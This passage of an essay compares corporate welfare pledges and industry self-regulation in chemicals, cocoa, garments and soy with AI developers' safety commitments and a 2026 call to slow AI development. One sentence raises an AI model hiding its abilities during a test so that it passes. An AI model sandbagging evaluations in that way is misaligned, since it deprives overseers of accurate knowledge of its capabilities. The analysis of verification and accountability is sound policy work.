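Some companies made progress on their egg pledges while abandoning their chicken pledges. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) listed Wagamama and Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, among restaurant companies reporting good progress on eggs. A month later Wagamama's owner and Yum!'s British chains were among those that left the chicken commitment. The same managers, facing many of the same campaigners, treated the two promises differently, so a company's good record on a cheap promise is weak evidence of what it will do with an expensive one.

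Cage-free egg pledges may also last longer than pledges about chickens raised for meat, because egg farmers who have torn out cages and built barns would have to pay again to go back. Farmers who raise chickens for meat can return to a fast-growing breed with the next flock.

### Following up a pledge

Campaigners publish trackers that name the companies falling behind. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (August 2026) praised Hershey and Campbell's for reaching 100 per cent cage-free eggs. It listed Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among companies that had removed their policies and missed the 2025 deadline. In Canada, every major grocer promised in 2016 to go cage-free by the end of 2025. Two months before the deadline, Mercy For Animals (2025) found that none had done so or published a clear plan.

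A low ranking does not always change a company's behaviour, so campaigners also return to companies they have targeted before. After Kroger missed its deadline, Humane World for Animals criticised it publicly in *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, and Animal Equality launched a petition, described in *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement* (Cervini, 2026).

The record of such repeat campaigns is mixed. Marriott postponed a pledge that was due in 2015, and The Humane League campaigned until the company made a broader one. By 2025 Marriott had quietly removed its promise to reach 100 per cent cage-free eggs, and campaigners targeted it again. Yet it reports that cage-free eggs made up about 91 per cent of egg spending at the American hotels it managed in 2025. Anyone who looked only at Marriott's two retreats from its promises would miss that most of the change in America had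 taken place.

Faunalytics counts the campaign against the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free, this time by 2032. But Bollard and Buckland reported in June 2025 that the company had already delayed its 2025 deadline by seven years, which is also 2032. If that order of events is right, the campaign may have made the promise firmer but did not bring the deadline forward.

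Getting companies to keep their pledges takes a lot of people. The Open Wing Alliance has 84 member organisations in 72 countries. The companies that haven't fulfilled their pledges tend to be the hardest to persuade. Campaigners who budget only for winning pledges will run out of money when the deadlines arrive.

### What did all this achieve per dollar?

In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the best-known estimate of what the campaigns achieved for their cost. His report, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life*, covers pledges that all groups won between 2005 and 2018, and the range in its title is per dollar spent. That August Bollard gave the range as 12 to 160 years, so the estimate seems to have come down after he read it.

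Šimčikas began with the number of birds the pledges covered and subtracted those that would have been cage-free anyway. In the United States, this left 160 to 210 million hens. He multiplied the total by the share of birds for which he expected companies to keep their pledges, and by the number of years he expected the effect to last (4 to 36). Then he divided by the campaigns' spending. A year counts as "affected" if a bird spends it in better conditions, which may still be poor.

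He expected follow-through of 48 to 84 per cent for hens. For broilers his range was 1 to 94 per cent, with a mean of 24, which was so wide that it ruled out almost nothing. The results so far, 64 per cent for eggs and 6 per cent for chicken, both fall inside his ranges, but they are shares of companies, whereas he forecast shares of birds. He also assumed that campaigners would spend little on enforcement, and they have spent a good deal. The chicken result therefore looks worse than his forecast, since companies fell well short of his mean even with the extra pressure.

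The estimate omits enforcement costs, which makes it too favourable to the campaigns. Šimčikas left them out because they were unknown, and warned that they might be most of the total. His later, more detailed calculation, which is unpublished, put reforms in 2019 and 2020 at 65 years per dollar, well below his current estimate for 2016 to 2018. Open Philanthropy has judged that an additional dollar for farm animals achieves only about a fifth as much as the average in his 2019 analysis. The first campaigns reached the companies that were easiest to persuade, so AI campaigners shouldn't expect each new promise to be as cheap as the early egg pledges.

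### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The record of egg pledges is most useful for judging AI promises that cost a company a known and modest amount, such as publishing a policy or giving evaluators three weeks with a model. Johnston worries that slowing down might cost an AI company more than any campaign could. The chicken pledges are a closer precedent for promises to slow down, because companies abandoned a pledge that would have raised production costs by perhaps a fifth. Delaying a leading model could cost far more than that, so even the chicken pledges probably understate how hard such a promise would be to keep.

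When the restaurant companies left their chicken-welfare pledges, they kept a general aim of improving welfare but dropped the clause that cost the most. Anthropic did much the same that month when it kept its testing and reporting but gave up its general commitment to pause. The restaurant companies left together, though, which made it harder for campaigners to single one out. AI developers could do the same by replacing their individual policies with a weaker common standard.

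Anyone judging the egg campaigns can compare companies' reports with the American government's regular count of cage-free hens. Outsiders can therefore see that compliance is 92 per cent while 46 per cent of the flock is cage-free. AI has no equivalent count, so even if every developer reported keeping its promises, outsiders would have no separate figure for how much risk remained.

Campaigners and companies also agree on what "cage-free" means, even when they argue about credits or which countries a pledge covers. The chicken commitment is more complicated, but it is a written standard that applies to every signer, and an outside body can check compliance. AI developers mostly set their own danger thresholds, so two companies can both keep their promises while accepting very different risks.

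Partial compliance may also achieve less in AI safety than in animal welfare. When Costco switches to cage-free eggs, its suppliers' hens are better off whatever Kroger does, so 64 per cent compliance brings a large part of the benefit. With the most dangerous AI models, one careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. If nineteen of the twenty Seoul signers kept their promises, the twentieth might still endanger the public, despite a compliance rate of 95 per cent.

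## What do chemicals, cocoa, garments and soy show about lasting change?

Between 1989 and 2013, chemical manufacturers, chocolate companies, clothing brands and soy traders made promises jointly with their rivals, as AI developers would have to do for a conditional pause. Food companies that promised to buy cage-free eggs did so individually, and each could break its promise alone. The joint promises are old enough to compare what the companies promised with what followed.

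### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry then faced public hostility and the prospect of stricter regulation, though no single campaign put a single demand to it. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one could harm the others, however careful they were.

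The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study.

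King and Lenox tested the programme by comparing members with non-members. They used a government register in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care. Because a pound of arsenic is far more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then calculated, for each facility:

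relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − weighted emissions expected for a facility of that size and type

A positive figure meant a facility polluted more than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged these figures for each company and checked whether they improved from one year to the next.

Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they put most weight on the more modest finding that membership had not sped up improvement. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

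Comparing members with non-members may understate the programme's benefits, a problem that also matters for AI. After 1989, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, some of its benefits appeared among the non-members.

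Later studies reached different conclusions depending on what they measured. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. One method put the reduction at about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent, while another put it at less than one a year. Accidents may be the fairer test, because an accident had helped start the programme. Neither result can show whether another Bhopal became less likely, because such disasters are too rare for a study to detect a change.

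The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Companies therefore had a reason to keep it going whether or not it reduced pollution.

### What outside certification changed

The association later made outside certification compulsory. It launched the system in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

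*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

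What the auditors had to check may explain these results. According to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a member had to show that it had a management system and was making progress, but didn't have to reach any set level of emissions. By 2002 laws also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so auditors may have had little left to change. The auditors that Illinois will require for AI developers could have the same difficulty.

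In 2026, the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires its members to take part in Responsible Care. The council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. According to its *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), members' rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017 and is a third of the rate for the whole chemical industry. That comparison doesn't show that the programme made members safer, because they are mostly large companies and may differ from the rest of the industry in other ways.

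A voluntary programme can also outlast the rules that support it. American regulations adopted in 2024 require an outside audit after a single reportable chemical accident. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed abolishing these audits or requiring them only after two accidents. The American Chemistry Council praised the proposal in *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026), and said in the same statement that its members would keep preventing accidents through Responsible Care, its voluntary programme.

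### Cocoa: a promise in place of a law

In 2001, after newspapers reported child slavery on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the US House of Representatives voted to spend $250,000 on developing a label for chocolate made without it. The chocolate companies protested that this was unrealistic. Senator Tom Harkin then told them that they would have to adopt a plan with deadlines, and persuade unions, campaigners and governments to join it, if they wanted "to avoid Senate legislation", as Harkin (2002) put it in *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor*. The industry's trade associations signed the plan that September, and nobody introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

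Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, who had proposed the label, gave their names to the agreement. The Harkin-Engel Protocol had six steps. The industry completed the first five, which included a public statement, advisory groups and a foundation. The sixth was much harder. It required the industry to set up, by July 2005, a credible system for certifying that cocoa had been grown without the worst forms of child labour, which include slavery and hazardous work.

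The industry missed that deadline. *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production* (Salaam-Blyther, Hanrahan and Cook, 2005), a report for Congress, recorded critics' complaint that the industry had developed only a pilot scheme in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. Harkin, Engel and the companies then agreed on a new target, and the targets kept changing after that.

| Agreed in | Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
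| 2001 | Certify cocoa across the industry | July 2005 | A pilot in two countries |
| 2005 | Cover half the cocoa-growing areas of those two countries | July 2008 | Extended again in June 2008 |
| 2010 | Cut the worst forms of child labour there by 70 per cent | 2020 | Missed |

The meaning of "certification" changed as well. In 2002 Harkin described a system that would certify chocolate products, and he hoped companies would later label them. By 2005 the word meant monitoring child labour on a country's cocoa farms and regularly reporting on it. Kazemi (2011), in *The Harkin-Engel Protocol*, judged that the industry had made the least progress on certifying products, which had been the most anticipated result.

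The 2010 target was weaker than the original promise in that it accepted that some of the worst abuses would continue. But it was much easier to check, since researchers could survey households instead of arguing about what counted as certification. The International Cocoa Initiative's *ICI Technical Summary 2018/19 NORC survey* lists three surveys, from 2008–09, 2013–14 and 2018–19. The first took place seven years after the companies signed, so the surveys can't measure the change since 2001.

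The last survey by the research organisation NORC estimated that 1.56 million children were in child labour in cocoa production in Ghana and Ivory Coast, according to Kakaoplattform's *NORC Report Information*. Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production* reported that this was 45 per cent of the children in farming households in cocoa-growing areas. NORC's *Increase in Hazardous Child Labor in Cocoa Production* (2020) found that hazardous child labour rose by 13 percentage points over ten years, while cocoa production grew by 62 per cent. NORC found no such increase over the last five of those years and took this as a sign that some programmes might be working.

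Engel was less generous, telling Fortune (2020) that the industry wanted to do "the minimum amount they can get away with". Twenty-five years after the House vote, American law still doesn't require the label.

### Can a promise that displaces a law be a success?

Campaigners gain by accepting a promise in place of a bill if the promise achieves more than the bill would have, allowing for the chance that the bill would have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labelling law would have cut abusive child labour by 20 per cent and had a 50 per cent chance of passing. The bill's expected reduction would then be 10 per cent, so a promise that achieved 15 per cent would have been a good exchange.

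The American cocoa labelling law might not have achieved much by itself. The United States bought only about 20 per cent of Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa exports, while the European Union bought about 65 per cent. Companies could have sent cocoa they could vouch for to the United States and sold the rest elsewhere. European trade associations endorsed the protocol, so it could in principle have reached far more farms than the law.

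To do that, however, the companies had to keep the promise, and the main pressure on them was the threat of a new bill. Salaam-Blyther and colleagues noted in 2005 that Harkin and Engel might return to legislation if the industry fell short. Harkin and Engel instead gave the companies more time, and each extension made the threat less believable. The protocol led to a foundation, field projects and much better information about child labour. It still failed to deliver its central promise, and nobody can know what the abandoned bill would have become.

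Legislators could have avoided this by passing a law that took effect automatically if the industry missed its deadline. By contrast, the 2023 White House commitments on AI lapse when regulation takes effect.

### Garments: a contract that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and labour groups had already been asking Western clothing brands for a binding safety agreement. Within weeks of the collapse, brands began signing one, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Their suppliers included about 1,600 factories with about two million workers.

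The Accord worked very differently from Responsible Care. Independent engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and published their findings and a repair schedule for each building. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand didn't meet its obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision.

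The unions used that power in 2016, when they brought two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the dangers identified in the first inspections, and by 2020 the figure was above 90 per cent. Most factories had missed deadlines, and only a minority had finished every repair on their original list. The share of repairs completed makes the Accord look somewhat better than the share of factories that finished all their repairs, because it includes repairs in factories where workers may still be in danger, such as one with new fire doors but no sprinklers.

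Repairs are still a better measure than deaths here, because collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are rare. The strongest experimental evidence comes from a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other North American companies founded. In a trial of 84 factories, the economist Laura Boudreau randomly chose some where the Alliance would enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied better with the law than the others and became slightly safer, and Boudreau found no sign that wages or employment suffered. The trial shows that pressure from foreign buyers can improve safety, but not how much the Accord's binding contract added, because the Alliance had a different one.

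The Accord's difficulties came more from factory owners and the Bangladeshi government, who objected to foreign inspectors, than from the brands. In 2018 the Accord faced a court order to close its Dhaka office. After long negotiations, it handed its inspections in 2020 to the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body whose board includes factory owners, brands and unions. Labour groups worried that owners would have too much say over inspections of their own buildings.

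The brands were still legally bound after the handover. In 2021 they and the unions signed an International Accord, which they extended to Pakistan in 2023. That year they also renewed it for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more that would take it to 2029. The unions had to negotiate each new agreement, because a contract binds the brands only until it expires.

### Soy: a ban on buying from cleared land

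In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against traders who bought soybeans from newly cleared parts of the Amazon, and threats of boycotts followed. The traders, who bought about 90 per cent of the region's soy, agreed to the Amazon Soy Moratorium. They would not buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cutoff date, later set at July 2008. The moratorium was temporary at first, but in 2016 the parties extended it indefinitely.

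One system monitored individual properties for the whole industry, so no trader had to build its own, and a farmer who cleared forest couldn't just sell to another member. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of soy expansion came from clearing forest directly before the pact, and that this share then fell to almost nothing. The area planted with soy still more than tripled, because farmers used land that they or others had cleared earlier.

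The pact also reduced deforestation beyond the soy fields, because newly cleared land was worth less if nobody could sell soy from it. In areas at risk of soy expansion, Rausch and colleagues put the reduction over the first ten years at 35 per cent, or 1.8 million hectares. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* cites a 69 per cent fall in deforestation between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities monitored under the pact. The first figure is better evidence of what the pact achieved, because the second also includes the effects of government policy and other changes.

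Researchers disagree about whether the pact pushed some of the clearing elsewhere. In the Maven case another company took over the work, while here farmers could clear different land. UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*, on the 2020 study behind the 35 per cent figure, reported no apparent shift to other regions or kinds of farming. Two researchers worked on both that study and the 2026 paper, which accepts evidence that some of the pressure may have moved to the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon. Even allowing for this, the paper calls the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever.

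The soy traders had never promised to prevent the fires, illegal logging and fragmentation that damage forests without clearing them. A separate study in three Brazilian states, described in Wood Central's *Brazil Cuts Deforestation by 80 Per Cent*, found that neither the moratorium nor three other policies had measurably reduced these problems.

### Why the traders left

Brazilian law lets Amazon farmers clear 20 per cent of their land, but the moratorium shut them out of the main market if they did. Farmers' groups thought this unfair, and politicians in the main soy states agreed. Mato Grosso passed a law taking tax breaks away from companies whose environmental standards were stricter than the law required. According to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026), the Mato Grosso law came into force on 1 January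 2026, and four days later the traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was leaving the moratorium. Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi were among the companies that gave up the commitment.

Companies could have stayed in Brazil's soy moratorium, but they would have lost the tax breaks. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) found that no companies remained on the list of signatories by July.

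The traders were also accused of forming a cartel. Brazil's competition authority called the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025 (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected that view in August 2026 and declared the pact constitutional, but it also upheld the states' right to withdraw the tax breaks (AP, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). Abiove's president thinks its members are unlikely to return to the pact, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*.

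Two findings weaken the farmers' case. Rausch and colleagues calculate that Amazon soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest left to clear legally, less than 1 per cent of the region's soy area. They also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the areas the moratorium covered. Some of the researchers work for environmental groups that took part in the moratorium and defended it in court, so they aren't neutral, though they have published their data. Even if the average farmer lost little, a farmer who owned forest and could legally have planted soy there had a real grievance.

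### Judging gains that lasted for nineteen years

The large companies persuaded by the soy campaign kept their promise for nineteen years. At the end of 2025 almost anyone would have called the campaign a success, but a month later those companies were leaving. Calling the change "not durable" is accurate, but it leaves out how long the promise was kept.

It helps to count how long the forest stood as well as whether it survives. If farmers clear a hectare in 2030 that they would otherwise have cleared in 2010, it has stored carbon and sheltered wildlife for twenty more years, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus about 0.7 million. They compare a future without the moratorium with one in which it continues, so their estimate measures what Brazil loses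 by ending the pact now and shouldn't be subtracted from the 1.8 million hectares saved earlier.

The number of years a promise was kept would be less reassuring for some AI commitments. Forest is lost gradually, so nineteen years of protection bring nineteen years of benefit. If a developer guards its most dangerous models well for five years and then stops, a catastrophe in the sixth year could outweigh the benefit of the first five. A temporary safeguard is worth most when people use the extra time, for instance to build defences or pass a law.

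The soy campaigners had that time too. In 2016 the parties agreed that the pact should continue until government protection was strong enough, but it never was. Rausch and colleagues doubt that a law would have been a safe replacement, because Brazil's legislators have been weakening environmental laws as well.

### What made the gains last or fail?

| | Responsible Care | Harkin-Engel Protocol | Bangladesh Accord | Soy Moratorium |
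|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Self-assessment, then outside audits of management systems | Disputed certification; household surveys from 2008 | Engineers inspect buildings and publish reports | Shared monitoring of each property |
| Enforceability | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Threat of a law | Arbitration against brands; lost orders for factories | Lost sales for farmers; traders free to leave |
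| Coverage of rivals | Most of American output, but a minority of companies | Main American and European trade associations | Over 200 brands; some large American ones stayed out | About 90 per cent of Amazon soy |
| Political support | Regulators propose weaker accident rules in 2026 | Lawmakers extend deadlines | Government presses for local control | States penalise members |
| Measured result | No faster cuts in emissions; perhaps fewer accidents | Target for 2020 missed | Over 90 per cent of initial dangers fixed | 35 per cent less deforestation in areas at risk over ten years |

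The garment Accord and the soy moratorium produced the clearest results, and in both, someone directly checked what campaigners cared about. Engineers inspected fire doors, and monitors checked whether the forest was still there. Responsible Care's auditors reviewed how companies were managed, which is a much less direct check on emissions. For AI, a published safety policy resembles a management system, while testing whether a model's safeguards resist attack is closer to inspecting the factory building.

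Clothing brands and soy traders also had an advantage over AI developers because they promised to police their suppliers, who bore much of the cost of changing. A brand could drop a dangerous factory and buy its shirts elsewhere. Chemical companies had to police themselves, as AI developers do. The nearest equivalent of the Accord in AI would be an agreement among chipmakers and cloud companies to stop serving any developer that failed an inspection.

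Companies that police themselves can rely on an outside body for enforcement. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute didn't need the power to punish members because the regulator had it. California's Attorney General could similarly enforce AI safety commitments, within the limits of the state's law.

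The soy moratorium was effective because it covered nearly all the rival traders, but this also exposed them to the charge of running a cartel. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would invite the same charge, and they would find it harder to answer if they had not involved a government from the start.

Political support is the factor campaigners control least. The soy moratorium had good monitoring and broad coverage, but it collapsed within days of a change in tax law. A contract like the Accord's would have made it harder for the traders to leave at once, but they could have declined to renew it. The Accord also faced political opposition, and survived partly because the brands it bound and the courts that could enforce it were outside Bangladesh. A state can similarly put pressure on AI developers by refusing contracts or tax breaks to companies whose standards are stricter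 than it wants.

### What four cases can't prove

These four agreements are famous and well documented, and each illustrates a particular lesson, so they are not a random sample of joint promises. Many others may have had strong verification and failed without attracting attention, or had no verification and worked well enough that nobody studied them.

Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of four causes. The Accord combined published inspections, binding arbitration and wide coverage, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most, or whether any would have worked alone. The more than 1,100 deaths in one morning may have mattered more than the Accord's design, because they made it very hard for a brand to refuse to sign.

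Some of the problems were harder to fix than others. A building with a cracked column needs an engineer and money. Child labour on small, scattered farms comes largely from poverty, and a contract as strict as the Accord's might have failed there too. Good verification may also reflect how easy a problem was to see. Cleared forest is visible from above, but an AI model that hides its abilities during a test might pass it.

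## How can anyone tell whether the campaign caused the change?

Anyone who credits Greenpeace with the soy moratorium is claiming that without its campaign, the traders would probably have kept buying soy from newly cleared parts of the Amazon. What would have happened without a campaign is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every judgement about credit depends on estimating it.

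### Credit as a difference

The estimate compares two probabilities:

credit = probability of the change with the campaign − probability of the change without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company is already 90 per cent likely to publish a safety policy this year because its rivals have done so. A watchdog's campaign raises the chance to 95 per cent, and the company publishes. The watchdog has a visible win but deserves credit for only 5 percentage points. Another group asks a different company to admit embedded evaluators and raises the chance from 5 to 30 per cent, but the company refuses. That group has no win to show its donors, even though its campaign raised the chance of success by 25 points, five times as much as the watchdog's.

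A campaign can also bring forward a change that was coming anyway. Say a company would have admitted evaluators in March 2028, and campaigners get them in by September 2026. The campaign deserves credit for the 18 months of extra outside scrutiny, although an observer would give it full credit at the end of 2026 and none at the end of 2028. If the company releases a model every three months, the evaluators examine six models they would otherwise have missed, which matters a great deal if one of them is dangerous.

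### Comparing companies and watching share prices

Comparing targeted companies with similar untargeted ones can give a biased estimate of what would have happened without the campaign, because campaigners don't pick targets at random. They may choose companies that look ready to give way, which makes campaigns seem more effective than they are, or the most stubborn ones, which makes campaigns seem less effective. Untargeted companies may also change to avoid being targeted next, so the comparison would miss some of the campaign's effect.

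Campaigners could solve the first problem by choosing at random which companies to press first. Suppose a watchdog randomly picked eight of the sixteen original Seoul signers, and six of those eight then published a good policy, compared with four of the other eight. Even if the pressure had no effect, random selection would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the pressed companies about 30 per cent of the time. There are too few frontier developers for this method to detect anything but a large effect.

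Share prices are another kind of evidence. Brayden King and Sarah Soule, in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They calculated each company's "abnormal return", the change in its share price around the protest minus the change expected from the overall market's movement. Protests lowered share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers and when they attracted more press coverage. They had less effect on companies that the press had already covered heavily, so protests against a famous AI developer may also have less effect.

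A fall in the share price suggests that investors expected the protest to cost the company money. It doesn't show that managers changed anything, or that the protest caused any change they made. The method also works only for companies with publicly traded shares, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in September 2026.

Other news can make it hard to tell how a decision affected a company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning that its delay to training a new model made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The blogger, a harsh critic of Anthropic, couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

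### Timing, testimony and process tracing

Timing is most useful for ruling causes out. The protest outside Dreamforce in San Francisco on 17 September cannot have caused a pledge made on 12 September, unless the company knew about the protest in advance. Timing helps much less when several possible causes all came before the change. Suh describes a study by Soule and colleagues of whether the American women's movement had increased support in Congress for women's issues. The two had appeared to be linked, but the researchers found that the growing number of women in paid work explained both the movement and the support in Congress.

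Insiders can sometimes say what managers were thinking, though few of them are neutral. A manager may misremember the reasons for a decision, and an employee who wanted a slowdown may overestimate how much the staff's complaints mattered. Messages written at the time, without expecting outsiders to read them, are usually better evidence than later interviews.

Process tracing combines these clues. The researcher sets out the steps by which a campaign could have changed a decision and looks for evidence that each one happened. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished tests by how much passing or failing them proves. In a "hoop test", the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. For example, a letter can't have persuaded executives who had never heard of it. In a "smoking-gun test", the researcher looks for evidence that would strongly support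 the explanation but needn't exist for it to be true. A memo giving the letter as the reason for a decision would nearly settle the matter, but most decisions leave no such memo.

Suppose a researcher starts out 20 per cent confident that an open letter changed a company's policy. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to show how each piece of evidence should alter that confidence. The probabilities in it are invented.

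| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the letter mattered | Chance if it didn't | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives discussed the letter before deciding (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| A memo gives the letter as the reason (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

A campaigner who proves that executives discussed the letter has only weak evidence that it caused the change, because they would probably have discussed it anyway. A company that points to the lack of a memo also has only weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

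### Should evaluators judge the campaigners instead?

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), argue that single wins and losses are too noisy to learn much from, because politics is chaotic, opponents adapt, and a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. They advise funders to evaluate advocates rather than individual campaigns, by asking whether an organisation judges its situation well, has the trust of the people it needs, and changes its plans when circumstances change.

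A funder who looked only at results would often back the wrong group. Suppose a skilled group wins 30 per cent of its campaigns and a less skilled one wins 15 per cent. After four campaigns each, there is a 24 per cent chance that the skilled group has won nothing, and a 48 per cent chance that the less skilled one has won at least once.

Evaluators still have to recognise skill, and if they never check their opinions against results, they may reward groups that are merely articulate, well connected or good at writing to funders. A capable group can also spend years on a demand that no company would grant. Teles and Schmitt's advice is sensible for a foundation with many grants, which can compare its judgements with results over a decade, but it doesn't help someone judge whether campaigners deserve credit for one particular pledge.

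### What happened in September 2026?

Amodei published his call to slow the pace of AI development on Saturday 12 September. Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed his proposals. Campaigners had spent years asking for statements like these, but several other events that summer could also explain them.

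| Candidate cause | Date in 2026 | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Street protests | From February | Messages in which executives discuss the protesters' demands |
| Leaders' own assessment of their models | From June at the latest | Internal forecasts or test results that changed plans before outsiders applied pressure |
| Hugging Face break-in | Disclosed in the week of 20 July | Costly action soon afterwards that the company explains by the break-in |
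| Employees' open letter | Late July | Executives who spoke up only after seeing that rivals' staff had signed |
| Official letters | August to 10 September | Legal advice to make a pledge before answering |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation | 8 September | Drafts of the essay begun or rewritten after that day |
| Coming share offerings | Anthropic listed on 19 November | Bankers' advice to speak out, or less caution after the listing |

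Almost none of this evidence is public, but the dates and statements that are public narrow the possibilities.

OpenAI had slowed down after the Hugging Face hack, before the September statements. It stopped work on its unreleased Astra model on 7 August, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. This is better evidence than any endorsement because a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors.

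OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to its own rules. It had decided that Astra might cross a danger threshold for hacking, and its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before development could resume. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) quoted Altman saying "we always said we would take action" if models outpaced safety work. If the framework led to OpenAI's response, people who had pressed companies to adopt such policies years earlier might deserve some credit, though OpenAI adopted its framework before the Seoul summit.

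In the essay, Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a more capable swarm of AI agents might do. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. His explanation fits the record reasonably well. Anthropic had said in June, before the break-in, that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, so the incident probably added urgency to a view the company already held.

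AFP reported that the summer's incidents prompted the employees' letter. That may be true, but the statement in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) doesn't mention them and gives the prospect of automated AI research as its reason. The organisers may also have begun earlier, since about a week would have been a short time to collect more than 1,000 signatures at rival companies.

The letter is also hard to count as outside pressure, since The Decoder lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. But campaigners played a part, because two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The clearest sign of their influence is in Amodei's wording, since he called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked to the letter. The letter therefore affected how he presented his proposal, but he might have made the same proposal under another name without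 it.

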